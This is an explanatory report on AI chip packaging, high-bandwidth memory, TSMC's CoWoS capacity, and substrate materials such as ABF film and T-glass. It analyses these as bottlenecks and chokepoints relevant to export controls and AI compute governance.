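# Chip packaging, substrates and assembly as points of control over AI computing power

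## What happens to an AI chip after the wafer is made

Semiconductor packaging turns the circuits on a silicon wafer into a device that a computer maker can solder to a circuit board. Chipmakers divide their work into a front end and a back end. In the front end, a factory builds transistors and their wiring on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that holds many copies of the same circuit. Everything that happens to the chip afterwards belongs to the back end: stacking, packaging, mounting on a substrate and testing. (Engineers also use "back end" for the metal wiring that goes onto the wafer itself, as the South Korean memory maker SK hynix points out in its primer. That work comes before packaging.)

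AI compute governance means steering AI by controlling access to computing hardware and knowing who has it. For instance, a government might stop a rival from buying AI chips or ask where a large batch of them has gone. It can intervene at the finished chip or at the machines that print circuits. The back end, meaning the steps after the wafer is made, offers more places to intervene because separate companies make an AI chip's parts in separate factories. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary on US policy, says that the United States could restrict memory separately from processors in December 2024 because different manufacturers make the two and a packager joins them later.

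### Why one piece of silicon is not enough

Lithography prints the circuits. The machine works much like a slide projector. It shines light through a mask (or reticle), a plate that carries the pattern for one layer, and its optics shrink the image and focus it onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced of these machines, explains that the machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. The factory repeats this layer by layer until the circuit is complete. Shorter wavelengths print finer features, so leading factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest layers and deep ultraviolet (DUV) light for many of the others.

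A standard EUV exposure covers a field of 26 by 33 millimetres, according to *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks* (van Gerven, 2024). That area, 858 square millimetres, is the maximum size of a die, a single piece of silicon with circuits on it. Nvidia's processors have been close to this limit for years. In *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*, Nvidia engineers Tirumala and Wong (2024) give areas of 815, 826 and 814 square millimetres for three successive generations. For the next one, Blackwell, Nvidia wanted more than 1,600 square millimetres, so it made two dies and joined them.

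Newer lithography will not lift the cap on die size soon. ASML's latest machines, called High NA, print finer features but expose only half as much area at once, so a die of today's largest size would need two exposures stitched together. TNW's *TSMC backs ASML's plan for bigger masks* notes that stitching slows production and leaves a seam where defects tend to appear. ASML and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, plan to remove the seam by replacing today's 6-inch masks with 12-inch ones (ASML, 2026). They aim to have the system ready for production by 2033.

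Even below the cap, large dies are expensive. Flaws land on a wafer more or less at random, so the share of flawless dies falls exponentially as the die grows. In the simplest model, doubling the area squares that share, so if 70 percent of dies are flawless at one size, 49 percent would be at twice the size. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, used two dies of about 665 square millimetres each in its top AI chip of 2025, and uses two of about 400 each in its 2026 chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, thinks the likely reason is yield (the share of output that works), since Huawei now depends more on a Chinese factory with a less mature process.

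### Why the memory has to sit so close

Memory is the other reason for putting several pieces of silicon in one package. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, from memory again. Nvidia rates Blackwell at 20 quadrillion four-bit operations a second, with memory bandwidth of 8 trillion bytes a second. To stay busy, the chip therefore has to perform about 2,500 operations for every byte it reads. Writing a reply for a single user requires about four operations per byte, because each half-byte weight needs one multiplication and one addition.

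Operators narrow this gap by serving many users at once, because the chip can then read the weights once for all of them. But each conversation also has its own stored data, which the chip must reread at every step. Patel and Singh (2026) conclude in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that bandwidth limits this part of the work however many users share the chip.

AI chipmakers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked vertically and placed beside the logic die that does the computing. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that one stack of the newest generation, HBM4, delivers 1,638 gigabytes per second, compared with 51 for an ordinary plug-in DDR5 module. Most of the difference comes from HBM's wider interface, which transfers more bits at once. Each of Blackwell's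 eight stacks has 1,024 data pins, so the package needs more than 8,000 data wires for memory alone.

A circuit board cannot fit enough wires between the memory and the logic, so the two have to sit millimetres apart. Chipmakers mount both on a shared layer of dense copper wiring, usually a piece of silicon, which can hold thousands of short connections, as Epoch AI explains. Short wires also save energy. Patel and Singh put the energy needed to fetch 64 bits from memory off the chip at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation, though these figures come from an older manufacturing process.

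Most ordinary processors avoid both problems. One die, or a few modest ones, gives a laptop all the computing it needs, and its memory can sit some centimetres away on the board. AI chips can also be built without HBM, but they do a narrower job. Ma and Patterson report that two American companies, Cerebras and Groq, filled very large dies with on-chip memory to do without HBM, but language models became too large for it and both companies later added external memory. Huawei's Ascend 950PR probably uses a cheaper memory of the type found in phones. The chip has half the memory bandwidth of the company's previous one, and Huawei designed it for processing prompts, the part of running a language model that needs the least bandwidth.

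### From wafer to tested package

Advanced packaging joins several pieces of silicon in one package with wiring far denser than a circuit board allows. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes a teardown of a B200 taken from a server, in which TSMC's advanced packaging method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), joins two logic dies of nearly the maximum size and eight HBM stacks from SK hynix. For chips of this class, Epoch AI estimates that factories make the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before shipment and that CoWoS packaging takes place about eight weeks before shipment.

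Testing starts before the wafer is cut. A machine presses a card of needles against the wafer, passes current through the dies and records which ones fail. The factory may also apply heat and extra voltage so that weak dies fail early. Memory makers can repair some dies at this point by switching in spare cells, as SK hynix describes. Without testing, a dead die could end up in a package with nine good components, and all ten would be lost. After testing, a tool cuts the wafer into separate dies, a step called dicing.

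ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports the separate process for packaging memory that SK hynix presented at Hot Chips, an annual conference on chip design. The company etches holes in the silicon and fills them with copper to make vertical connections (through-silicon vias), then thins the wafers and stacks up to 16 memory dies on a base die that handles traffic with the processor. The very wide interface depends on the vertical connections, which give the upper dies a short path down to the base. Thinning keeps the stack from being too tall. An HBM4 stack is 775 micrometres high, which leaves about 46 micrometres for each of 17 layers, including bonding gaps.

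Thin memory dies bend easily. Memory makers either press them together using heat, with a film between each layer, or melt all the solder bumps that join them and let a liquid epoxy fill the gaps. The second method works better with bent dies. The filling protects the stack and helps carry heat out of it. SK hynix then tests each finished stack, because a bad one would waste costly space in the package.

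Logic and memory next go side by side onto the interposer, the densely wired layer that connects them, and attach to it through tiny dots of solder called microbumps. In the oldest version of CoWoS, the interposer is a slab of silicon of up to about 2,700 square millimetres, according to TSMC's *CoWoS* page, and the company recommends other versions for anything larger. Blackwell uses one of those, CoWoS-L, in which a moulded layer carries the coarser wiring and small silicon bridges provide the densest connections between neighbouring dies. Blackwell's two dies need the interposer to exchange 10 terabytes a second, which lets them work as a single processor. The interposer also provides the thousands of short wires that connect the HBM to the logic.

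In the silicon version, according to WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)*, TSMC next thins the interposer until its vertical connections show on the underside, then adds larger solder bumps there and cuts the wafer into individual assemblies. The HBM goes in early, so it has to survive all these steps. It also cannot be removed without damaging everything around it, whereas computer makers used to add memory last and could easily replace a faulty module.

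Each assembly then goes onto a substrate, the layered board at the bottom of the package. The research firm SemiAnalysis explains that the substrate holds the connections that attach the package to a circuit board. Its wiring fans out from the tightly spaced bumps above to the more widely spaced contacts on the circuit board below. Without the substrate, the silicon could not draw power or exchange data with the rest of the server.

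The substrate also has to stay flat, which gets harder as packages grow. Silicon and the materials under it expand by different amounts when heated, so a large package tends to warp. *Designing High-Performance and Thermally Feasible Multi-Chiplet Architectures enabled by Non-bendable Glass Interposer* (2025) lists cracked dies, deformed substrates and misaligned connections as the results.

Final test catches faults before chips reach a customer's data centre, since a die that passed testing on the wafer can still fail after packaging. The tester presses the finished package into a socket, stresses it with heat and voltage, checks it at the extremes of its temperature range and inspects the outside for cracks and missing solder balls.

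*Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026) models a large AI processor whose assembly succeeds 88.6 percent of the time. With twice as many pieces on the interposer, the rate drops to 78.6 percent. Both figures fit a 99 percent chance of success for each piece, with 12 pieces in the first case and 24 in the second. At that rate, assembly of Blackwell's ten pieces would succeed about 90 percent of the time. A packager with a 97 percent success rate per piece would complete only about 74 percent, and each failure would waste working logic and memory chips. Small differences in skill therefore cause large differences in output, which matters for anyone who hopes to copy the process quickly.

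### What an export control is

An export control is a rule that makes a seller get the government's permission before it ships certain goods to certain buyers. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and runs the American rules for chips. A company must apply to BIS for a licence to send a listed product to a listed country, and BIS can refuse. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a special licence. Under a foreign direct product rule, BIS also claims authority over items made abroad if their makers used American software or technology. In December 2024 it extended this authority to some chipmaking equipment just because the equipment contains a chip made with American technology, though firms in Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries received exemptions, according to AI Frontiers.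 BIS needs this reach to control the back end, because TSMC and SK hynix are not American companies.

### Bottlenecks and chokepoints

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage currently limits total output. In 2025 the bottlenecks were CoWoS packaging and HBM. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used nearly all the world's supply of both but only a small part of its advanced logic dies, so more logic dies would not have produced many more AI chips. By March 2026, Chiam, Xie and Wang judged in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (2026) that TSMC's most sought-after logic wafers had become the main constraint, with memory close behind and CoWoS easing.

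A chokepoint is an input that one actor or coalition can deny to a chosen target, which cannot soon replace it. EUV lithography is the standard case. Export controls keep the machines out of China, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-built ones until after 2030, which leaves the country's leading chip factory with about half of TSMC's transistor density. A chokepoint is easy to confuse with an ordinary shortage because both involve scarcity, but a shortage has no intended target. The 2025 shortage of CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging, hurt Nvidia and other American customers most, and it eased as TSMC added capacity. More capacity at ASML, which makes the EUV machines, would not help a Chinese factory that is barred from buying them.

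## Locating packaging, assembly and test capacity

Parts of chip packaging are concentrated, although the industry as a whole looks widely spread, with hundreds of plants across Asia. To find the concentrated parts, an analyst has to split the back end into steps: joining logic to memory, mounting the assembly on a substrate, ordinary assembly of simpler chips, and testing. The machines for each step need their own entries. For each step, the analyst then records the leading firms, where they are headquartered, where their plants are and how much spare capacity they have.

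Companies that assemble, package and test chips for others (OSATs) often have their headquarters and plants in different countries. Amkor, the second-largest OSAT, has its head office in Arizona but does most of its work in Asia, including at plants in South Korea, Vietnam, the Philippines and Shanghai. JCET, the largest Chinese OSAT, owns plants in South Korea and Singapore.

For a legal order, the location of a company's headquarters matters most, because the government there can order the company to stop serving a customer, including from its plants abroad. The country where a plant is located can also give it orders, and the United States can restrict some foreign companies' sales through the foreign direct product rule. In a blockade, only the plant's location matters. If ships and aircraft could not leave Taiwan, Amkor's plant there would be cut off along with the Taiwanese-owned ones.

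In a shortage, the important figure is spare capacity, because a customer that loses one supplier needs another with room on its lines. Even a supplier with idle machines has to adapt its process to the customer's chip and show that the packages survive testing, so a line that packages phone chips cannot quickly replace one that packages AI chips.

### TSMC's hold on advanced packaging

DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, forecasts in *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) that TSMC will package 85.8 percent of the 26 million high-end AI chips that cloud data centres are expected to receive in 2027. TSMC's head office is in Hsinchu, and nearly all its advanced packaging is also in Taiwan. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, listed sites at Tainan, Zhunan and Chiayi in *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024), and reported in April 2026 that most of the further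 growth would be in Tainan and Chiayi. A Taiwanese legal order and a blockade of the island would therefore affect almost the same capacity.

TSMC has very little spare CoWoS capacity. The shortage seemed to be easing in March 2026, but demand caught up again. Asked in July about competition from Intel, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed a supply-chain report that TSMC was considering raising prices by up to 20 percent, which TSMC has not confirmed. By late November the lines were still full and TSMC was giving AI chips priority, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026). Makers of server CPUs, the general-purpose processors in data centres, were taking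 their orders to Amkor and to ASE, the largest packaging company, and its subsidiary SPIL.

Spare capacity is hard to infer from usage data. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used 99 percent of CoWoS supply in the first quarter of 2025 and between 83 and 86 percent in each later quarter of that year. The remainder includes idle lines, capacity used for other designers' chips, and errors in the estimate, so treating all of it as spare would overstate what TSMC could offer a new customer.

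The allocation among customers also matters, because a cut in output hurts those with the largest shares. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of CoWoS at 53.4 percent in 2024 and 58.5 percent in 2025. According to Wallstreetcn's *谁在抢CoWoS？* (2026), which relays bank research, Morgan Stanley forecasts that Nvidia will need 56 percent of wafers in 2026 (780,000 of 1.38 million) and 45 percent in 2027 (1.2 million of 2.68 million). AMD's demand would quadruple to 530,000 wafers, about half of them for server CPUs that AMD mostly sends to ASE, SPIL and Amkor. Excluding those CPUs, Nvidia's share in 2027 would be close to 50 percent.

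*Further upside for CoWoS capacity expansion* (2026), by the Taiwanese brokerage KGI, bases its breakdown by customer on what TSMC can supply, because customers want far more than that. In a shortage, a customer's share of output can differ from its share of demand, and only the share of output shows who would lose chips if a plant stopped.

### Where the capacity figures come from

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, but it said at its May 2026 symposium that capacity should grow by more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce. Wallstreetcn puts the starting point at about 10,000 wafers a month. Five years of 80 percent growth would raise that to roughly 189,000, which is close to what banks expect for 2027, though the starting point is also an outside estimate.

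Most forecasts of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026 lie between 115,000 and 140,000 wafers a month, and many come from the same few sources. iTiger's *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* reports that the bank raised its figure from 100,000 to between 120,000 and 130,000 after an industry survey. TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026) reports that the Japanese bank Mizuho raised its own from 120,000 to 140,000 in July 2026. TrendForce's June range of 120,000 to 140,000 came from a Taiwanese newspaper that cited unnamed institutional investors. Several articles with the same number may therefore rely on one bank's survey.

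Epoch AI uses a lower range, 90,000 to 110,000, which it takes from DIGITIMES and SemiWiki, an industry website. It estimates each month's supply by drawing a straight line between year-end figures, then divides the wafers each chip designer used by that supply to get the designer's share. If true capacity is higher than Epoch AI's figures, each designer's share is lower than it estimates.

The evidence for the 2028 figure is weaker. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of a TechNews article, reports that TSMC plans to expand from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028. TSMC has not published such a target, so the 260,000 figure is a press report of the company's intentions.

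Earlier forecasts also now look too low. In December 2024, the newspaper report behind TrendForce's article forecast 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Two months later, SemiMedia's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity to reach 75,000 wafers/month by end-2025* (2025) forecast 150,000 only in 2028 or 2029. KGI now expects 170,000 by the end of 2027, and *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports market talk of at least 200,000. Anyone using the early 2025 forecasts to estimate how long a CoWoS shortage could last would have assumed far too little growth.

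Two differences in definition explain some of the remaining conflict. One is whether a figure covers only TSMC or the whole industry. UBS expects the industry to have capacity for 160,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, while the investors whom TrendForce cites expect nearly 200,000, including 50,000 to 60,000 of new capacity at packaging companies. The other is whether a figure reflects the monthly rate in December or the total for the year. If TSMC grows steadily from 70,000 wafers a month to 130,000 during 2026, it can process about 1.2 million wafers that year. Multiplying the December rate by twelve would give nearly 1.6 million.

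Forecasts for 2027 disagree. Wallstreetcn cites one that predicts a shortfall of about 700,000 wafers, more than 30 percent, whereas TrendForce's investors expect the gap to shrink to about 10 percent by the end of 2026 and conditions to improve after that. UBS expects industry capacity to reach 250,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. Assuming steady growth from 160,000, the same arithmetic gives about 2.46 million wafers over the year, just under the 2.475 million that UBS expects customers to want. But KGI thinks most of TSMC's new capacity will arrive in the second half, which would leave a shortage for much of the year. Supply also depends on the packaging companies delivering their share, and some customers may not accept them as a substitute for TSMC.

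Estimates conflict even for past demand. Wccftech reports a UBS forecast that Nvidia would need 678,000 wafers in 2026, almost 40 percent more than in 2025. That implies about 485,000 for 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 377,000. Estimates of the packaging companies' capacity also conflict. DIGITIMES expects ASE and SPIL to pass Amkor in CoWoS-type capacity for the first time in 2027, but Wallstreetcn puts them ahead at the end of 2026, with 30,000 wafers a month to Amkor's 20,000.

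### Why wafers are a poor measure of chips

All these figures are in wafers, and the number of AI chips on a wafer depends on the size of the package. The industry measures that size in reticles. One reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine prints at once, roughly 850 square millimetres, though chippub, a chip newsletter, notes that TSMC has used about 830.

The standard formula for the number of whole dies on a round wafer also gives a first estimate for packages:

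N = πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one piece. The first term divides the wafer's area by the area of one piece. The second subtracts the pieces that the round edge cuts off. For a 300-millimetre wafer and a package of 3.3 reticles, S is 2,805 square millimetres, so N is 25.2 minus 12.6, or about 12. For 5.5 reticles, S is 4,675 square millimetres, so N is 15.1 minus 9.7, or about 5.

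The formula works well for small dies, but here the edge correction removes half or more of the total, so drawing the layout is safer. The last column of this table gives the number of square packages that fit in a straight grid if the outer 3 millimetres of the wafer stay empty.

| Package size | Area | Formula | Drawn on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | 2,805 mm² | 12 | 16 |
| 5.5 reticles | 4,675 mm² | 5 | 9 |
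| 14 reticles | 11,900 mm² | below zero | 2 |

The formula fails completely at 14 reticles. Real packages are rectangular, so actual counts will also differ somewhat from those in the last column. Instead of using the formula, Epoch AI adds up the areas of the logic dies and memory stacks, estimates the dimensions of the interposer, and works out how many fit on a wafer. Nvidia's Blackwell has more than 1,600 square millimetres of logic and eight memory stacks of 11 by 11 millimetres. Together these take up about 2,570 square millimetres before any gaps, so 3.3 reticles is a reasonable size for its interposer.

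Forecasts that give both wafer and chip counts provide a check on the formula. Wallstreetcn gives 180,000 wafers for 3.6 million of Google's AI chips (TPUs), or 20 per wafer, and 270,000 wafers for 6.75 million AMD server CPUs, or 25 per wafer. By the formula, the package would measure about 2.4 reticles for the TPUs and 2 for the CPUs. Both sizes are plausible, but the forecasts do not include package sizes, so they cannot show whether the formula is right.

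A broader comparison supports the drawn counts over the formula. DIGITIMES' forecast implies that TSMC will package about 22 million high-end AI chips in 2027. If its capacity grows steadily from 130,000 to 170,000 wafers a month, it will process 1.8 million wafers, which works out to about 12 AI chips per wafer. Some of those wafers will carry CPUs and network chips instead, so the wafers that carry AI chips must average more than 12. The formula gives 12 only for packages of 3.3 reticles, and fewer for larger ones. TSMC's head of packaging said in August 2026 that packages of 5.5 reticles were already in volume production, with yields above 98 percent, according to TrendForce.

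When packages get larger, wafer capacity can grow much faster than the number of packages. At 16 packages per wafer, the 70,000 wafers a month of late 2025 could carry 1.12 million packages. At nine per wafer, 130,000 wafers a month could carry 1.17 million. Wafer capacity would almost double, but the number of packages would rise by only about 4%. Computing power would still grow, because each new package holds more silicon. To estimate how much AI computing a plant supports, an analyst should convert wafers to packages, subtract the failures, and then convert the result to a common unit such as H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power.

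Round wafers become more wasteful as packages grow, and TSMC plans packages the size of 14 reticles for 2028. It is therefore developing packaging on rectangular panels. TrendForce reported in April that the pilot line would be complete by June 2026, with mass production in 2028 at the earliest. Once TSMC does some of its advanced packaging on panels, capacity figures in wafers a month will no longer cover all of it.

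### Other suppliers of advanced packaging

Customers who cannot get enough capacity from TSMC have a few alternatives. According to Wallstreetcn, ASE and SPIL together should have 50,000 wafers a month of CoWoS-type capacity by the end of 2027, and Amkor 30,000. With TSMC at 170,000, the packaging companies would have almost a third of the industry's capacity. Their share of high-end AI chips will be much smaller, because they and Intel together package only the 14.2 percent that TSMC does not. Wafer capacity alone therefore understates TSMC's hold on high-end AI chip packaging.

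Intel offers EMIB, which embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of using a full-size interposer. Wallstreetcn reports that EMIB uses a third to a fifth as much silicon as CoWoS and costs 30 to 50 percent less per chip, with yields above 90 percent. The yield is lower than that of CoWoS, which offsets part of the saving. Google has ordered a version of EMIB for its next TPU, and Nvidia plans to use it in a later generation. Samsung sells a rival method called I-Cube and also makes its own memory and logic. Both companies are headquartered outside Taiwan and could keep working through a blockade of the island, but a customer would have to redesign its package to switch to either.

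Nobody can add much capacity at short notice. Chen reports lead times of at least seven to nine months for packaging equipment, and Wallstreetcn reports more than a year for some bonding and inspection machines. KGI also lists land, trained staff and cleanrooms as constraints. TSMC can add capacity faster by reassigning space, and KGI expects it to use part of a plant meant for stacking logic dies to do CoWoS instead.

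### Ordinary assembly and the machines behind it

Ordinary assembly is far less concentrated. Most chips need only one die, a simple substrate or metal frame, and a protective case. Many companies can do this, and customers can often move orders between them. China and Taiwan each had somewhat under a third of the world's assembly and test capacity in the early 2020s. Malaysia's government puts the country's share at about 13 percent, and the Philippines, Vietnam, South Korea and Singapore also have large plants. Deloitte expects India, Vietnam and Malaysia to gain more assembly and testing from American and European efforts to diversify.

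Ordinary assembly also has some slack. When the leading Taiwanese packaging companies reached full capacity in October 2026, orders began passing to smaller ones such as OSE and Greatek, as 三立新聞網's *台積電CoWoS將漲價2成？* (2026) reported. A government that closed one country's ordinary assembly plants would cause delays and higher prices, but much of the work could move elsewhere. The same government could stop production of most of the world's AI chips by closing TSMC's plants at three sites. Chinese companies also assemble chips in large volumes, but their share of ordinary assembly is a poor guide to whether they can package AI chips.

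The table below combines the entries. The shares for ordinary assembly, packaging companies and machines are rounded industry figures from 2022 to 2025. They measure different things (capacity, revenue or sales), so they give only a rough idea of concentration.

| Step | Leading firms and their home | Where the work is done | Latest figures | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS at TSMC | TSMC (Taiwan) | Tainan, Zhunan, Chiayi | About 130,000 wafers a month at end-2026 and 260,000 by 2028, from AsiaAI.FYI; Nvidia's share 58.5% in 2025, from Epoch AI | Almost none |
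| CoWoS-type packaging elsewhere | ASE with SPIL (Taiwan), Amkor (US) | Mainly Taiwan and South Korea | 50,000 wafers a month at end-2026 and 80,000 at end-2027, from Wallstreetcn | Filling with server CPUs |
| Intel's EMIB | Intel (US) | Mainly US and Malaysia | Yield above 90%, from Wallstreetcn | Seeking customers |
| Samsung's I-Cube | Samsung (South Korea) | South Korea | Total capacity unpublished | Seeking customers |
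| Ordinary assembly and test | Many | China, Taiwan, Malaysia, other Asian countries | China and Taiwan just under a third each, Malaysia about 13% | Some, mostly at smaller firms |
| All work by packaging companies | ASE (Taiwan), Amkor (US), JCET (China) | Across Asia | About 45%, 15% and 12% of the ten largest firms' revenue | Leading Taiwanese firms full |
| Dicing and grinding machines | Disco (Japan) | Japan | Disco about 70–80% of sales | Long lead times |
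| Bonding machines | Besi (Netherlands), ASMPT (Singapore), Hanmi (South Korea) | Europe and Asia | Leader varies by bonding method | Long lead times |
| Test machines | Advantest (Japan), Teradyne (US) | Mainly Asia | Advantest over half, Teradyne most of the rest | Long lead times |

Production of the machines is more concentrated than the assembly work that depends on them. A plant in Malaysia, Taiwan or China is likely to cut and thin its wafers on Disco's equipment and test its chips on Advantest's or Teradyne's. Japan could therefore put pressure on packaging companies outside its direct authority by restricting new machines, spare parts and service. These restrictions would act slowly on a plant that already has its equipment, whereas a packager's refusal to accept a customer's wafers takes effect at once. Governments have started to restrict equipment in this way. Deloitte notes that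 the Netherlands restricts exports of some measuring and inspection equipment because it is used to stack chips.

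## Locating dependence in substrates and their materials

A packaging line cannot finish a chip without a substrate to mount it on. Companies in several countries make substrates for large chips, including Ibiden in Japan, Unimicron in Taiwan and Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea, so no single government controls them all. But two of the materials in these substrates each come mostly from a single Japanese company. Ajinomoto has more than 95 percent of the market for the insulating film between a substrate's wiring layers, according to TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026). Nittobo makes about 90 percent of T-glass, the cloth that keeps large substrates flat, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains*.

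An analyst can find this kind of dependence by tracing the substrate back through its suppliers one at a time. Nittobo melts glass, spins it into yarn and weaves the yarn into cloth. Laminate makers soak the cloth in resin and bond copper foil to it. Substrate makers use the laminate as a stiff core and build up layers of film and copper on both sides.

| Input | Leading suppliers | Where they make it | Largest share | Supply in 2026 |
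|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substrates | Ibiden (Japan), Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus (Taiwan), Samsung Electro-Mechanics (South Korea) | Mainly Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia | Split among several firms | Taiwanese lines full |
| Core laminate | Resonac and Mitsubishi Gas Chemical (Japan) | Japan and other Asian countries | Split among several firms | Lead times above 20 weeks |
| T-glass cloth | Nittobo (Japan) | Fukushima, with some yarn from Taiwan | About 90% | Short until at least the second half of 2027 |
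| ABF film | Ajinomoto (Japan) | Kawasaki and Gunma | Above 95% | AI customers first since August |

### How the film becomes a substrate

The film is called ABF, for Ajinomoto Build-up Film. A substrate maker first drills holes through the core and plates them with copper, so that signals can pass from one side to the other. It then presses a sheet of ABF onto each side, hardens it with heat, burns tiny holes through it with a laser and plates copper lines onto its surface. Those lines form one wiring layer, and the maker adds more layers in the same way until the board has enough. The film has to insulate neighbouring lines, hold very fine copper lines in place, absorb little of a fast signal's energy and survive the heat of every later layer.

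Bigger chips need more film because their substrates are larger and have more layers. Palliser Capital, an activist investment firm that wants Ajinomoto to charge more for ABF, compares several generations of Nvidia processors in a March 2026 presentation. The substrate for Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, measures 55 by 55 millimetres and has 12 layers. Blackwell's measures 80 by 75 millimetres and has 14, and the one for the coming Rubin Ultra measures 155 by 75 millimetres and has 18. As a rough estimate, multiplying area by layers, Blackwell needs 2.3 times as much film as Hopper, and Rubin Ultra 5.8 times as much. Makers also lose film to defective substrates. Palliser puts the yield of large substrates at about 80 percent, so a maker has to use enough film for about 125 to get 100 good ones.

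Large boards also take up more of a factory's capacity, because substrate makers process whole panels and cut them into boards at the end. Song (2026), in *'Insulating Film' Emerges as a New Bottleneck for AI Chips*, cites a Meritz Securities estimate that a panel 515 millimetres square yields 270 boards of 830 square millimetres but only 20 boards of 10,000 square millimetres. A substrate maker's panel capacity therefore overstates how many AI chips it can supply, just as wafer capacity does for CoWoS.

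### Why large packages warp

A substrate made of resin, glass and copper shrinks more than silicon as it cools. The difference in length is

ΔL = L × Δα × ΔT

Here L is the length of the piece, Δα is the difference in expansion per degree, and ΔT is the drop in temperature. Solder hardens at about 220 °C and locks the silicon to the substrate, and the package then cools by about 200 °C to room temperature. A substrate that is 100 millimetres wide and expands by 10 parts per million per degree more than silicon would shrink by 100 × 0.00001 × 200 = 0.2 millimetres more than silicon of the same width.

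The silicon in a real package covers only part of the substrate. Under a silicon assembly 50 millimetres wide, the two materials' expansion differs by 0.1 millimetres, or 0.05 at each edge, where the solder bumps are typically only about 0.15 millimetres apart. The solder stops the materials from sliding past each other, so the package bends when its temperature changes, like a strip of two bonded metals. The bend can crack solder joints or lift the package's corners off the circuit board.

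This gets much worse with size, because for a given curvature the height of the bow grows with the square of the length. If designers changed nothing else, going from Hopper's 55 millimetres to Rubin Ultra's 155 would make the bow nearly eight times as high.

T-glass reduces the mismatch because it expands about as much as silicon does. It expands by 2.8 parts per million per degree, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Reportedly Plans 2028 Next-Gen T-Glass* (2026). Silicon expands by just under 3, and E-glass, the ordinary cloth in cheaper boards, by about 5.4. The resin around the cloth expands far more than either glass, but the glass is much stiffer and limits the resin's expansion.

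As a rough estimate, replacing E-glass with T-glass lowers the core's expansion by 2.6 parts per million, the difference between the two glasses. If the whole substrate's expansion fell by the same amount, the gap with silicon in the example would shrink from 10 parts per million to 7.4, and the mismatch from 0.2 millimetres to about 0.15. Nittobo plans a cloth for 2028 that expands by only 2.0 parts per million, which would remove another 0.016 millimetres on the same assumption. The real gains are probably smaller, because the core only partly determines how much the outer layers of film and copper expand.

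### Why a new material means testing the whole package again

Replacing one film or cloth with another requires changes elsewhere in production. A new film changes how the substrate expands, how well copper sticks to it and how much of a signal it absorbs. The substrate maker has to readjust its lasers, ovens and plating baths, and the packager has to check that the bumps still line up after heating. The chip designer then has to put finished packages through long tests of heat, cold and humidity, because a crack that appears after a few hundred cycles would ruin logic and memory worth far more than the substrate.

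This process, called qualification, applies to one combination of materials at a time. Palliser says customers qualify ABF separately for each process, and switching risks lower yields, a redesign and product delays. Ajinomoto also develops the film to order, according to Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026), a machine-written summary of the company's own briefing. A rival therefore has to match many versions of ABF and win approval for each. Palliser has an interest in making Ajinomoto look irreplaceable, but independent analysts make a similar point about T-glass. Bilal Hachemi, who follows substrates at the research firm Yole Group, told Tom's Hardware that "it is not easy to replace the T-glass", because its electrical and thermal properties suit the cores of AI chips.

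### The shortage of glass cloth

T-glass ran short before ABF did. In June 2025 Nittobo announced that it would raise the price of its glass cloth by 20 percent from August. Wang and Kuo reported in February 2026 that the shortage had continued into the new year and that Unimicron had raised its substrate prices (*Fiberglass shortage persists in 2026, Unimicron increases substrate price*). Resonac raised laminate prices by about 30 percent from March 1, according to SemiMedia, and Mitsubishi Gas Chemical did the same a month later. Lead times for laminate, normally eight to ten weeks, passed 20 weeks.

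Nittobo cannot expand quickly, because T-glass needs special electric furnaces that run at 1,600 to 1,700 °C. The company is spending ¥15 billion ($96 million) to raise capacity at its Fukushima site by up to three times. TrendForce's *2026 T-Glass Supply Shortages* (2026) forecasts no new capacity before mid-2027, and Hachemi expects the shortage to last until at least the second half of that year. He also says Nvidia went directly to Nittobo to secure cloth, the first time he has seen a chip designer go so far up this supply chain. Smaller buyers may have to compete for the remaining cloth.

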